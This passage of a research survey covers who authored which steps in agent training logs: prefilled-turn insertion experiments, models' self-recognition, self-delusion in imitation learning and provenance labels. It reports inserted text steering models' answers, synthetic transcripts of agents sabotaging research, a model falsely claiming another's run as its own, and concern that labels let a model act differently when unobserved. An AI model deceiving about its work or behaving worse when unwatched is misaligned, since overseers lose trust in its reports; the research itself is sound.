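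In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) reverse the order and have a small learner take over from a stronger model. The agent buys stock for a simulated food wholesaler over 90 days. They first trained a learner to copy 65,235 commands from successful runs by leading models. Its predictions of held-out text improved greatly, but when it took over on day 60, it broke down in 17 of 24 attempts and never beat the original run. They suspect that the public logs lacked the stronger models' private reasoning, so the learner copied commands without the thinking behind them.

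They then restored the business to the state a stronger model had left it in on some morning after day 60. Another learner finished the quarter four times from that point, and they rewarded the attempts that earned more than the original run. Each morning starts a new conversation, so the learner inherited the state of the business more than a transcript of earlier actions. On a business it had not seen, the trained learner reversed its decisions to protect customers from shortages 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8. Its average loss fell by $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so the financial gain is uncertain. The two experiments also used different base models, so they do not cleanly isolate the effect of copying.

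### People in the logs

Some published datasets also record people stepping into agents' runs. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people complete 400 tasks with a web-browsing agent that they could pause, override and restart. The log records who acted at each step. The paper reports 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps, though its averages of about one human step per task imply far fewer human steps.

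People stepped in to correct mistakes, get past obstacles such as awkward menus, and act on preferences they had not stated, such as a brand of toothpaste. Interventions of this last kind make poor training examples, because the model could not have inferred the preference from its input.

Some people rarely intervened, some stepped in late and finished the task themselves, and others made short corrections and handed control back. A model trained on logs of the late takeovers would mostly learn how people finish tasks, while logs of the short corrections show brief repairs followed by more of the agent's work.

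Guo and colleagues trained models to predict these interventions from the history, the current page and the agent's next planned action. Training raised their best model's accuracy from 23.9% to 85.3%, the same as always predicting that nobody will step in. Unlike that rule, the model did identify some interventions. Its F1 score for them, which ranges from 0 to 1 and counts both misses and false alarms, was 0.30, compared with 0.29 for Gemini 2.5 Pro without special training. The models could therefore predict only roughly when a person would step in.

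*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger record of work with coding agents, with almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. It links each session to the code the developer finally saved and marks each line as human or agent work. Agents wrote virtually all the code in 41% of sessions and none in 25%. About 59% of the code agents produced survived, and people deleted most of the rest. Developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work in about 46%. They are early adopters working on public projects, so other users may behave differently.

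Most human steps in these sessions are messages, which the chat format labels as the user's. But a developer can also edit a file directly between turns without telling the agent, which may later mistake the new lines for its own. The saved record can show who wrote those lines even when the agent's input does not.

Other researchers have built on these logs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an earlier release with another source to study 20,574 sessions. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) labels 6,923 agent steps, about a third of them from *SWE-chat*, by whether someone should intervene. It includes flawed steps from which the agent was already recovering, so that a model does not learn to intervene after every error. The paper selects mostly critical moments, so its dataset does not show how often people intervene in ordinary work.

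Lauffer and colleagues suggest that human experts could replace the stronger model in their method. Logs of ordinary use could not directly substitute for data collected this way, because people choose when to step in. A person's click also lacks the written reasoning that precedes an agent's command, so a learner could tell the two apart at every step. A model could write the missing reasoning, but the human step would then be partly the model's work.

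## How well detectors and language models identify who wrote which part

Outside detectors have to estimate from examples how each author writes. A language model reading its own history can instead compare the text with what it would have written.

### Locating the change of author

Early studies used texts with a single change of author. In the online game RoFT (Real or Fake Text), players read a ten-sentence passage that a person began and guess where a language model took over. A random guess is right about 10% of the time. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Text Using Sentence-Level Segmentation* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which players found the exact boundary in 23.4% of cases and training helped them somewhat.

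Task 8 of SemEval-2024, a language-processing competition, included a contest for programs that find the boundary between human and machine text. The winners, Qu and Meng, combined several language models that labelled each token as human or machine, and trained them with a loss designed for segmentation.

Later datasets contain more complicated mixtures. *Mixture of Detectors* (2025) includes texts that a person begins and a model finishes, texts written in the opposite order, and texts in which the two alternate throughout. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, removes passages from human texts and has models fill the gaps. It labels a sentence as machine-written if any part of it falls in a filled gap, even if a person wrote most of the sentence.

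A definition of boundary detection that suits a single handover fails for a short takeover, which has two switches. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) defines the task for a fixed number of switches. The correct answer is the labelling that has that many switches and differs from the true record on the fewest tokens. Suppose a person writes 60 tokens, a model writes 10, and the person writes 30 more. If the definition requires exactly one switch, the best labelling marks only the first or last token as the model's. It gets 11 tokens wrong and misses the model's entire passage.

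High scores can also come from accidental differences in formatting. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten collections of scientific documents. In several, the human texts kept the line breaks of the PDF files they came from, while each machine text was one unbroken block. Line breaks and three other formatting features separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.996. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random machine text higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

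Voznyuk and Grabovoy re-wrapped the lines of machine-written abstracts without changing the words, which reversed 20–27% of a public detector's correct decisions. Standardising the formatting before training reduced the gap between a detector's performance on familiar and new data from 0.32 to 0.22, so formatting explained only part of the gap. These results are for whole documents, not for texts with two authors.

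### Inserting text into a model's own turns

A prefilled turn is text that someone else places on a model's side of a conversation. Mid-run switching creates such turns whenever one model continues another's work. Wang and colleagues tested whether models can identify prefilled turns and whether they follow them.

The experiment started with 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. Each question had seven wordings, and only those that a model answered the same way all seven times were kept for that model. This left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. The questions had to be trivial because a model might reject a harmful passage for its content without recognising that the passage was not its own.

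The inserted text took one of three forms: the start of the model's reasoning, the first roughly 25 words of its answer, or a complete earlier answer. It either supported or opposed the model's usual choice. After the model continued the conversation, the experimenters asked it whether all its earlier text was its own, and counted "not me" as detection. Separately, another model judged whether the continuation showed what Wang and colleagues call resistance, meaning that it abandoned the position in the inserted text.

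The table shows the results for Opus 4.5 when the text argued against its usual choice.

| Inserted text | Detected | Detected, but followed | Not detected, but resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier answer | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never flagged text it had produced in the conversation as inserted. Sonnet 4.5 detected more insertions than Opus 4.5, including 89% of the inserted reasoning passages, but had a few false alarms. Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, detected almost no insertions.

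In this comparison, the model under test had written the inserted text itself when instructed to argue for a given option. The experiment therefore measures whether the model can tell that it did not write the text in this conversation, not whether it can tell its own writing from another author's.

Better prompting helped a lot. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, it detected up to 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. Inserted earlier answers remained harder to detect. Even with reasoning or a detailed explanation of prefilling, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of insertions detected and the share of genuine texts correctly judged genuine) was only about 70% for them. Questions that did not mention tampering led to fewer detections than the standard question.

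A warning at the start of the conversation raised both detection and resistance. But it also made Opus 4.5 abandon its genuine earlier answer in 12% of cases instead of 1%.

Across all models and conditions, detection and resistance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. A model may return to its usual answer simply because it prefers that answer. Another test supports this explanation. On 331 questions about ethics and the model's own values, Opus 4.5 resisted 86.8% of opposing insertions into its reasoning, up from 48.7% on the trivial questions, while its balanced detection accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to chance. It usually treated the inserted position as a loaded question or as its own mistake.

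### Style, content and accidents

Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted texts while keeping the same arguments, to separate the effects of style and content. Rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. Arguing against the model's usual choice multiplied them by less than 2. Content affected resistance more than style did. Arguing against Opus 4.5's usual choice multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, while rewording had little effect.

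This does not hold for every model. Gemini 3 Flash was no better at detecting reworded text, but an opposing argument multiplied its odds of detection by 3.7.

Some models that seemed unable to detect insertions could do so when the difference in style was larger. When the inserted text used childish internet slang such as "h-hewwo", Gemma 3 27B classified it as not its own 95.7% of the time, but it did so for only 1% of texts in capital letters with many exclamation marks. DeepSeek V3 still missed more than 90% of the slang insertions. Strange styles may also lead a model to role-play, so these rates are not directly comparable with the main results.

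Opus 4.5 gave different reasons for its verdicts depending on the type of insertion. For inserted reasoning, 97% of its explanations cited an odd structure, usually the visible tag that marked the text as reasoning. For inserted openings, it mostly cited an unfamiliar voice. For complete earlier answers, half cited a contradiction, which could arise because the model had already changed its mind by the time it was asked.

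The visible tag cannot fully explain detection, even where it is the stated reason, because detection fell sharply when the experimenters changed only how they produced the text inside it. They showed the model five of its own ordinary answers before asking it to write the insertion. Opus 4.5 then detected 6% of the reasoning passages and none of the other two types. Sonnet 4.5's detection rate fell from 89% to 4% for reasoning and from 66% to 3% for openings. Examples of a model's natural style therefore make insertions much harder for that model to detect, at least when it also writes them.

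### Longer histories and newer models

In longer transcripts, Wang and colleagues found more ways for a model to identify authorship correctly for the wrong reason. They showed models 500 synthetic transcripts of AI agents doing things like sabotaging research. Opus 4.5 disowned the agent's turns 88% of the time. They had no genuine transcripts of such behaviour by Opus 4.5 for comparison, so the result could reflect a refusal to accept blame.

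They therefore also used harmless transcripts, some written by the model under test and some by others. With the simplest wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on programming runs but only 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% on programming runs and 74% on chats. A general ability to recognise one's own work should not vary this much between types of transcript.

The bias towards claiming successful runs was most noticeable in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini claimed a successful run by Sonnet 4.5 as its own and wrote that it remembered "the whole thinking process".

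The hidden tags in GPT-5.2's messages came from a fault in how the evaluation software reloaded saved conversations. The fault turned an internal message number into text that the model could read but that an experimenter checking only the transcript viewer would not see. Keeping the tags instead of removing them changed Opus 4.5's rate of attribution by 24 percentage points on chats, and by about 9 points in the opposite direction on programming runs.

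In a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues made 2,772 items from 198 conversations by leaving one assistant turn unchanged or replacing it, usually with another model's text. Every model was given the same items and rated how likely it was that the turn came from a different source than the assistant's other turns. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. That figure excludes 198 items whose replacement came from an unrelated conversation and was too easy to spot. GPT-5.2 scored 0.66, and three older GPT models scored below 0.5, meaning that they tended to rate original turns as more likely than replaced ones to come from a different source.

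The original conversations came from public datasets, so the tested model had usually written neither version. A high score shows that a model can detect a turn that does not fit with the others. This helps to find a change of author, but it does not require the model to recognise its own writing.

Newer models may be better at a related task, telling real conversations from ones with model-written user turns. *Section 7*, part of an online digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview scored 0.35 above chance on this task, compared with 0.19 for Opus 4.6 and −0.01 for Haiku 4.5. Each model judged fakes it had generated itself, so the stronger models also faced better fakes. But a model could be good at spotting fake user turns without being able to identify insertions into its own turns.

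### Finding the edited part

Detecting that a text contains foreign material is easier than locating it. Opus 4.6 had the best AUROC in the controlled test but scored only 0.12 out of 1 when it had to list the inserted sentences. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.55, although its AUROC was below chance. The scoring method probably explains much of this reversal. Most replacements covered a whole turn, so the correct answer included every sentence in the turn, and a model that listed only the most suspicious sentence got little credit. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly judged that a turn was foreign but listed just one of its 13 sentences.

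*Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (Zhu, Bassman and colleagues) tested smaller edits. One model wrote a story, a second model changed part of it, and the first had to find the change. Across six models and 36,000 stories, accuracy was always above chance but depended heavily on the pair of models. One model could be good at finding another's edits even if the other was not good at finding its edits. Accuracy fell as stories got longer, and edits near the beginning or end were the hardest to find.

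Reasoning models seem to be worse at finding edits to their chains of thought, the reasoning they write before an answer. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They edited half of the chains and warned the models that the chains might have been edited. Accuracy was usually slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, even when they deleted the second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's.

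When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, the models found it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on one set of questions. They found a deleted or reworded step in fewer than 10% of cases. They were no better at spotting changes in their own reasoning than in another model's. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models notice abnormal reasoning in general and do not rely on knowledge of their own style.

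The contrast with Opus 4.5's 95% may come from differences in the models, the edits, or how the inserted reasoning was presented. Opus 4.5 saw it as visible text between tags, because closed models do not let experimenters prefill their private reasoning. Napa and colleagues could edit the private reasoning of open models, but could not test the leading closed ones.

### Reacting without saying so

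Models rarely mention foreign text unless asked about it. When Wang and colleagues only asked 14 models to continue the controlled conversations, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, a passage about programming software had replaced an assistant turn. Claude Sonnet 4 identified the passage as foreign when asked, but otherwise ignored it.

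A model's probabilities can change in response to an insertion even when the model does not mention it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced each "the" that 19 open models wrote in their answers with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and made the models continue from there.

In every model, the tokens after a swap were on average 0.06 to 0.54 nats less predictable than those in an undisturbed answer. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies included a remark that a word was out of place. Fewer than 0.1% of replies overall included a statement that a word had been substituted. Explanations that attributed the word to a typo, the user's question or the model's own joke were more common.

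A nonsensical word makes any text harder to continue, whoever wrote it, so the rise in unpredictability does not show that the models detected interference. But it does mean that an insertion can affect a model's behaviour even if the model's output never mentions it. Asking a learner who wrote which part is therefore a poor test of whether authorship affects its behaviour.

### Recognising one's own writing

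Outside a conversation, models are often bad at recognising their own texts. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models which of ten models had written a passage, and their accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. When asked only whether they had written it themselves, most rarely said yes. Most also scored below 90%, the accuracy a model would get by always saying no if it had written one text in ten.

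Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found a more limited ability in that chat model. When shown one text at a time, Llama3-8b-Instruct distinguished its own writing from people's with 57% to 66% accuracy on three datasets, but could not do so reliably on a fourth. The base model, which lacked the additional training that produces a chat assistant, performed at chance on all four.

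Length was an important cue. In most datasets, the chat model's texts were longer than the human ones. When the experimenters cut the paired texts to the same length, the model could still usually tell its own text from a human's, but had little or no success telling it from other chat models' text. It may therefore have recognised a style that chat models share.

Ackerman and Panickssery also found a direction in the model's internal activations that affected its claims of authorship. Adding this direction to the activations made the model claim to have written nearly any text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing nearly any text, so these claims depend on an internal signal that can be wrong. The effect also appeared when they changed only the activations for the text being judged, not those for the answer.

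The chat format supplies such a signal. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, gave 25 open models identical messages labelled as coming from the assistant, the user or the system. In 13 models, the internal representation of the assistant's message was clearly distinct from the other two. Only seven of those 13 also identified the assistant's message as their own, and the others as not their own, in their replies. None of the 12 models without the internal difference did so.

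Changing a small part of the representation could reverse these answers. When the team replaced that part of an assistant message's representation with the values the same text had as a user message, the models stopped identifying the message as their own. The edit also affected behaviour when the models weren't asked about authorship. In a guessing game whose rules depended on who had announced a secret number, it changed which role several of the models played.

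These models treat the assistant's role marker as a label for who wrote the text, and in a prefilled turn that label is false. A model can detect the inserted text only if other evidence, such as style, outweighs the label.

### A signal that appears during training

Some models treat their own writing differently from other models' writing, even when both have the same role marker. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this with entropy, which is lower when a model is more confident about the next token. They had five chat models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 questions, with every answer marked as the assistant's. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The difference was roughly zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats for those with about 70 billion.

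Surprise seems to be one cause. A model's own text contains mostly words that it gave high probability, and entropy tends to fall after such words. Artificially raising an internal signal of surprise also raised entropy.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct used a different mechanism to answer a question about authorship. It was asked to think of a food and given a prefilled answer beginning "Haggis is". It correctly reported the prefill, but stopped doing so when the experimenters replaced its stored representation of the request with that of a request to describe haggis. It seems to have compared the answer with what it had intended to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models check their output against earlier intentions. The part of the representation that tracks surprise and entropy did not affect the answer about authorship, so a model could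 be less confident after text it did not write and still fail to report that text.

All these experiments put foreign text into a model's history after training, so they do not show that a model in imitation training uses provenance to choose its behaviour. Asvin G. and Lindsey's tests of OLMo-3 32B, which has public versions from each stage of training, do indicate when the model's sensitivity to its own text appears. The base model lacked this sensitivity. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, entropy was lower on the model's own text, but only when the text was on the assistant's side of a conversation. Training on preferences between answers extended the effect to text in other positions, and reinforcement learning strengthened it.

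Supervised fine-tuning is a form of imitation, and the example answers here did not come from the model as it was at that point in training. A model can therefore become sensitive to its own text without training on it. But lower entropy means only that the model is more confident about its next token, and its choice of action may stay the same.

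## Telling the model who acted

A model that cannot distinguish its own earlier actions from those of a better-informed demonstrator can treat its own guesses as evidence. The demonstrator's actions can reveal information that the learner lacks, and a learner trained only on demonstrations draws the same inferences from its own actions, even though they add no such information. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion. They show in *Shaking the foundations* that it can occur even in a model that predicts the demonstrator perfectly, and their analysis is the main argument for provenance labels.

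### Seeing an action and taking one

In their smallest example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The learner sees many such rounds but never gets the prize's location in advance.

The learner then plays alone and opens box 1. In every demonstration where someone opened box 1, the prize was there. A learner that relies on those demonstrations will therefore be certain of a prize before it looks inside:

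P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

The true chance is ½, because the learner chose without knowing anything about the boxes.

The calculation above conditions on the action. Conditioning on an event means looking only at the cases where it happened to see what else was true in them. Intervening means making the event happen, whatever its usual causes, to see what follows. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates the difference with a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. The pavement gets wet whether you find the sprinkler on or turn it on yourself, but only finding it on is evidence about the season.

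Researchers write an intervention with the "do" operator. When the learner opens box 1 itself, the choice has no connection to the prize's location, so the action drops out of the calculation:

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = ½

Using this rule requires knowing what causes what. If a host put the prize in whichever box the player had chosen, opening box 1 really would guarantee a prize.

The learner can still learn from the result of its action, since a frog in box 1 means the prize is in box 2. But the demonstrator never finds a frog, so the demonstrations don't show what to do after finding one.

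Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give a similar example about a stock trader. The trader has private information, buys before the price rises, sells before it falls and always makes a profit. A model trained on the trades without that information learns that both buying and selling lead to profit. It then trades at random and predicts a profit every time. Douglas and colleagues suggest that a language model can make the same error when it guesses that the author of a research paper is "Maxwell". It treats its guess as if it were written by someone who knew the author's name, then generates sentences that support it.

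### When guesses reinforce themselves

Over several steps, self-delusion can make a learner repeat a mistake despite evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five levers, where the best lever pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which lever is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

Suppose the learner starts with no information, pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. The demonstrator is six times as likely to pull lever 3 when it is the best lever as when it is not, so a learner that mistakes its own pull for the demonstrator's multiplies the odds that lever 3 is best by 6. The failure to win divides those odds by 3, so overall they double, and the learner's belief that lever 3 is best rises from 20% to 33%. If the learner treats the pull as an intervention, it updates only on the failure, and the belief falls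 to about 8%.

In one simulated run of 20 pulls, the learner that conditioned on its own actions pulled the same wrong lever 19 times, never tried the best one and won five times. It settled mainly on a wrong lever in two of its three runs. The learner that treated its actions as interventions was pulling the best lever almost every time by the end of each of its three runs.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2022) tested a similar game over many settings, with 100 trials of 2,000 steps in each. Its two learners both used Bayes' rule exactly and differed only in whether they counted their own past actions as the demonstrator's. The learner that didn't matched the demonstrator whenever the feedback carried any information. The learner that did sometimes matched the demonstrator and sometimes repeated its first random choice forever, and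 a small change in the settings could switch it from one outcome to the other.

The lever example helps explain these sudden changes. If the feedback were right 95% of the time instead of 75%, a failure would divide the odds by 19, which outweighs the factor of 6 from the learner's own pull, so the learner would usually try another lever. A demonstrator who makes more mistakes is also safer to clone in this game. The demonstrator's choices are then weaker evidence about the best lever, so the learner infers less from its own choices.

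Swamy and colleagues also trained neural networks to control a simulated running robot. The demonstrator knew the target speed, while the learner knew only whether it was going too fast or too slow. A cloned policy performed worse when given the last five steps, even though they should have helped it work out the target. The policy trained with DAgger showed no such sharp decline. A tendency to repeat actions could also explain the cloned policy's decline, so the lever game is cleaner evidence for self-delusion.

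Self-delusion matters less when the learner's observations reveal what the demonstrator knew. If a camera shows the child in the road, the learner doesn't need to infer the child's presence from the braking. But Ortega and colleagues note that when something important stays hidden, neither more demonstrations nor a larger model removes the error.

### Factual and counterfactual training signals

Their remedy is to train the learner on the consequences of its own choices. Each training run begins with a hidden fact, such as the prize's location, which the demonstrator knows and the learner does not. At each step:

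1. The learner predicts the demonstrator's action, draws an action from that prediction and carries it out.
2. The demonstrator says what it would have done. The learner's loss is −log of the probability it gave to that action.
3. The environment responds to the learner's action. The learner's loss is −log of the probability it gave to that response.

Ortega and colleagues call the signal in step 2 counterfactual, because the demonstrator's action never takes place, and the signal in step 3 factual, because the response does take place.

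In the box game, the learner opens box 1 and finds a frog half the time, so it learns from the factual signal to expect a prize with probability ½. If the game allows a second try after a frog, the demonstrator says to open box 2. From this counterfactual signal, the learner picks up a recovery that never appears in the demonstrations. The method works because the learner chose without knowing the hidden fact, so its actions in the training data carry no information about that fact.

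Step 2 is close to DAgger with the learner always in control, and Swamy and colleagues point out that the method is equivalent to forward training with a logarithmic loss. But DAgger targets covariate shift, which matters less if the learner can copy the demonstrator exactly, while Step 2 targets self-delusion, which affects even such a learner.

The training program has to know whose step is whose. If it used the learner's own action as the target in step 2, it would train the learner to copy its guesses. The learner itself needs this information when its history can contain steps by both parties. Suppose the demonstrator opens the box in half of the training rounds and the learner in the other half. Without a label, the best prediction after seeing box 1 opened is

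½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%

which is wrong in both cases. With a label, the learner can predict 100% after the demonstrator's choice and 50% after its own. Averaging also spoiled the AA/BB example under scheduled sampling, but there a label made matters worse, because the recorded target ignored what the model had written. Here the box's contents and the demonstrator's advice are correct whoever opened the box.

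Ortega and colleagues therefore recommend treating an observed action and the same action taken by the model as two entirely different symbols. Three yes-or-no actions then have 64 possible histories instead of 8. The same applies to conversation, where a word can be evidence about what the user knows only if it came from the user. A model that may receive a word from either source needs training on both forms.

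Old recordings can't supply the counterfactual signal. If the learner opens box 2 where the recorded demonstrator opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what the demonstrator would have done next. The rest of another recording can't fill the gap, because the prize may have been somewhere else in that one. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) works around this by having the learner explore by itself and train a second model to infer the hidden fact from what happens. The learner then uses that model to interpret the old demonstrations and to guide its own actions.

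Douglas and colleagues show how to fix part of the problem without a demonstrator. They trained a small transformer on games in which an expert sets 15 switches to open a padlock. Ten of the correct settings never changed, but the other five were random and known only to the expert. After training, the model was overconfident that its own attempts had opened the lock. Retraining it on those attempts, with failures marked as failures, reduced the KL divergence between its predictions and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18.

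The share of games the model solved hardly changed after retraining, going from 16.3% to 17.1%. The model had learned that its guesses might be wrong, but retraining didn't give it the code. A model retrained this way may also treat every past action as a guess, including those of an expert who knows the code. That is harmless if the model always works alone, but in an interleaved run it needs a label showing which actions to learn from.

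### What a label cannot supply

Even a learner that knows which steps are its own lacks the demonstrator's knowledge. Under Ortega and colleagues' scheme, it in effect guesses the hidden fact, choosing each possibility in proportion to its probability, and acts as the demonstrator would if the guess were true. Suppose the box game lets players look inside for a small fee. The demonstrator never pays because it knows where the prize is, so the learner won't learn to pay either.

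This limit appears in recent work on language models. In on-policy self-distillation, the student sees only the question, and its answer is scored by a teacher, which is a copy of the student that also sees a worked solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under one common loss, the best student matches the teacher's average behaviour over everything the teacher might have seen. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, warns that students can learn to skip a stage of reasoning that they need but the teacher didn't.

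Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with a 4B model in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*. Given eight tries at each of 725 competition problems, the model solved 76.4% from the question alone and 95.9% when it could also see the solution. But students trained by teachers with this kind of help scored 56% to 63% on a separate contest, while the reference model scored 66%. The contest has only 30 problems, so these drops amount to one to three problems.

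Some students wrote about "the given solution" when they had seen only a question. In a separate test, Du and colleagues let a teacher continue the student's text for a few words wherever the two disagreed strongly. They counted 507 references to the teacher's private notes and 64 recognisable corrections. Their method shows the teacher only the parts of the solution that the student has reached and the next steps, and gives less weight to advice that the student was very unlikely to produce itself. It solved an average of 72.5% of problems across four contests, 6.7 percentage points more than the standard method.

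This failure came from the targets, which would have made sense only if the student had seen the solution. A provenance label would not have prevented it, because the student generated every token in its history.

### Labels in current use

Existing systems give models several kinds of label, though few record exactly who took each step.

| Label | What it applies to | What it records | Usual setting in use |
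|---|---|---|---|
| Role marker | A message | Which side of the conversation it is on | "Assistant" for the model's messages |
| Source label | A document | Website, language or type of text | None, or a source chosen for its style |
| Advantage tag | An action | Whether it went better than expected | Positive |
| Run metadata | A run or part of one | Speed, quality and mistakes | Fast, high quality, no mistakes |
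| Provenance label | A step | Demonstrator or learner | "Model", if truthful |

Chat formats come closest to what Ortega and colleagues recommend, because they mark the user's words separately from the assistant's. But they don't show who wrote the assistant's words. When a person or a stronger model writes an example answer for training, that answer usually has the same "assistant" marker as the answers the model will write itself when deployed.

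Source labels are common in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large model trained with the content type, language, domain and source in front of each document. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) added web addresses to documents, and their 1.6B model matched one trained normally on 50% more data. Replacing each address with a random string worked equally well, so a label only has to group texts consistently. An arbitrary token for "the learner did this" should therefore work as well as the word "model".

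Robotics work often labels the quality of an action instead of who took it. Amin and colleagues put an "Advantage: positive" tag just before the robot's action in the model's input. On a laundry task, their method completed far more folds per hour than two other ways of learning from the same data. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the method to humanoid robots in shops. *π0.7* (2026) adds scores for speed and quality and marks mistakes, which lets the model train on failures and on runs by earlier models.

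These experiments show that large models can make good use of labels, but none compares training with and without labels that mark which steps in a run were the human's and which were the model's. The evidence that such provenance labels help still comes mostly from theory and small simulations.

### Choosing the label at deployment

When the model acts alone, the truthful label for its past steps is "model". How it acts after that label depends on its training, as the box game shows. In that game, the true chance of a prize after the learner's own choice is 50%.

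| Label on the learner's choice in use | Who opened boxes in training | Predicted chance of a prize |
|---|---|---|
| "Model" | Demonstrator only | Could be anything |
| "Human" | Demonstrator only | 100% |
| "Model" | Both, with truthful labels | 50% |
| None | Each half the time, without labels | 75% |

If the training data contained only human demonstrations, it never included the "model" label, so it doesn't determine how the model will respond to that label. A car might drive well after steps labelled "human" and badly after the same steps labelled "model". Labelling the model's own steps "human" avoids the unfamiliar label but gives the model false information. If the model brakes by accident, the label indicates that a person braked, perhaps for a child the sensors missed.

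Training the model to reproduce its own old steps under the "model" label would make the label familiar, but would also teach it to repeat its old mistakes. It is better to let the model act, label those steps "model" and train it on what the demonstrator would do next. If the model drifts towards the verge, those steps are labelled "model" in the history and the training target is the person's steering back to the lane, so the model learns to follow its own correctly labelled steps with the demonstrator's behaviour.

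Training also needs to include long stretches of the learner's own steps, because in use the learner takes every step. If the demonstrator takes a randomly chosen 10% of steps, only about 0.6% of runs reach step 50 without a demonstrator step (0.9⁴⁹). A network may generalise from mixed histories. Some runs in which the learner acts alone and the demonstrator only supplies targets would test this directly, but they take up the demonstrator's time, and the labels may be poor if the demonstrator can't feel the effect of the controls.

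A label placed before an action instead works as a request. An engineer could label all of the car's past steps "model" and then ask for the action a "human" would take next. The history stays accurate as long as that label is changed to "model" once the car has acted.

Requests can work even when what they state is false. Gao and colleagues put invented web addresses before test questions, such as one for a fact-quiz site, and their model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2. On one set of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9% when the questions followed the address of a real trivia site and 53.6% when they followed the address of a forum known for offensive content.

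But Ortega and colleagues warn that choosing a goal or result for the model to aim at is itself an action, and can cause self-delusion. Suppose drivers overtake on a blind bend half the time and wait the other half. The road is clear in 90% of cases, and a tag based on the result marks those overtakes positive and the crashes negative. Waiting earns a positive tag 30% of the time. Overtakes then make up 75% of positive steps (0.45 out of 0.60), so a car asked for a positive step will overtake more often than the drivers did. Every positive overtake in its training data happened on a clear road, but asking the car for a positive step doesn't change the 10% chance that the road is blocked.

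### Leaving the label out

Without labels, a model can infer who acted from style, mistakes and context, and adjust its predictions. If it assigns 80% probability to having opened the box itself, it will predict a prize with probability 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 1 = 60%. This is closer to the truth than 75%, but a reliable label would give exactly 50%. In practice, models often infer who acted poorly, as the tests of inserted text showed.

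Training with labels may even weaken this ability. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that, in models trained on artificial languages, source labels made the models worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short prompt. With longer prompts, they did as well as models trained without labels. A learner trained with provenance labels could therefore be slow to notice a change of author when a label is missing.

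When Gao and colleagues labeled all of a model's training data with web addresses, it averaged 50.3 on tests without them, compared with 55.7 for a model trained the ordinary way. Leaving the addresses out of the last 10% of training raised the average to 56.7. Amin and colleagues also drop their tag at random during training, so that the robot can act with or without it.

A learner that will always work alone does not need labels showing who acted if it trains on its own runs with the demonstrator's targets, because every past action is then its own. Labels are most useful when people will keep intervening. If a person brakes for a child whom the sensors missed and then hands back control, a learner that knows a person braked has reason to stay cautious, while one that takes the braking for its own mistake may speed up. The safety case for withholding labels is that they would also let a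 model behave differently when it knows it is acting alone.

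## Keeping the model from knowing who acted

A model can behave well after a person's steps and badly after its own only if something in its input distinguishes them. If nothing does, any bad habit the model has in deployment will also appear in training, where the demonstrator's example corrects it. This argument from indistinguishability is the main safety case for hiding from the model who took each step.

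### What the argument needs

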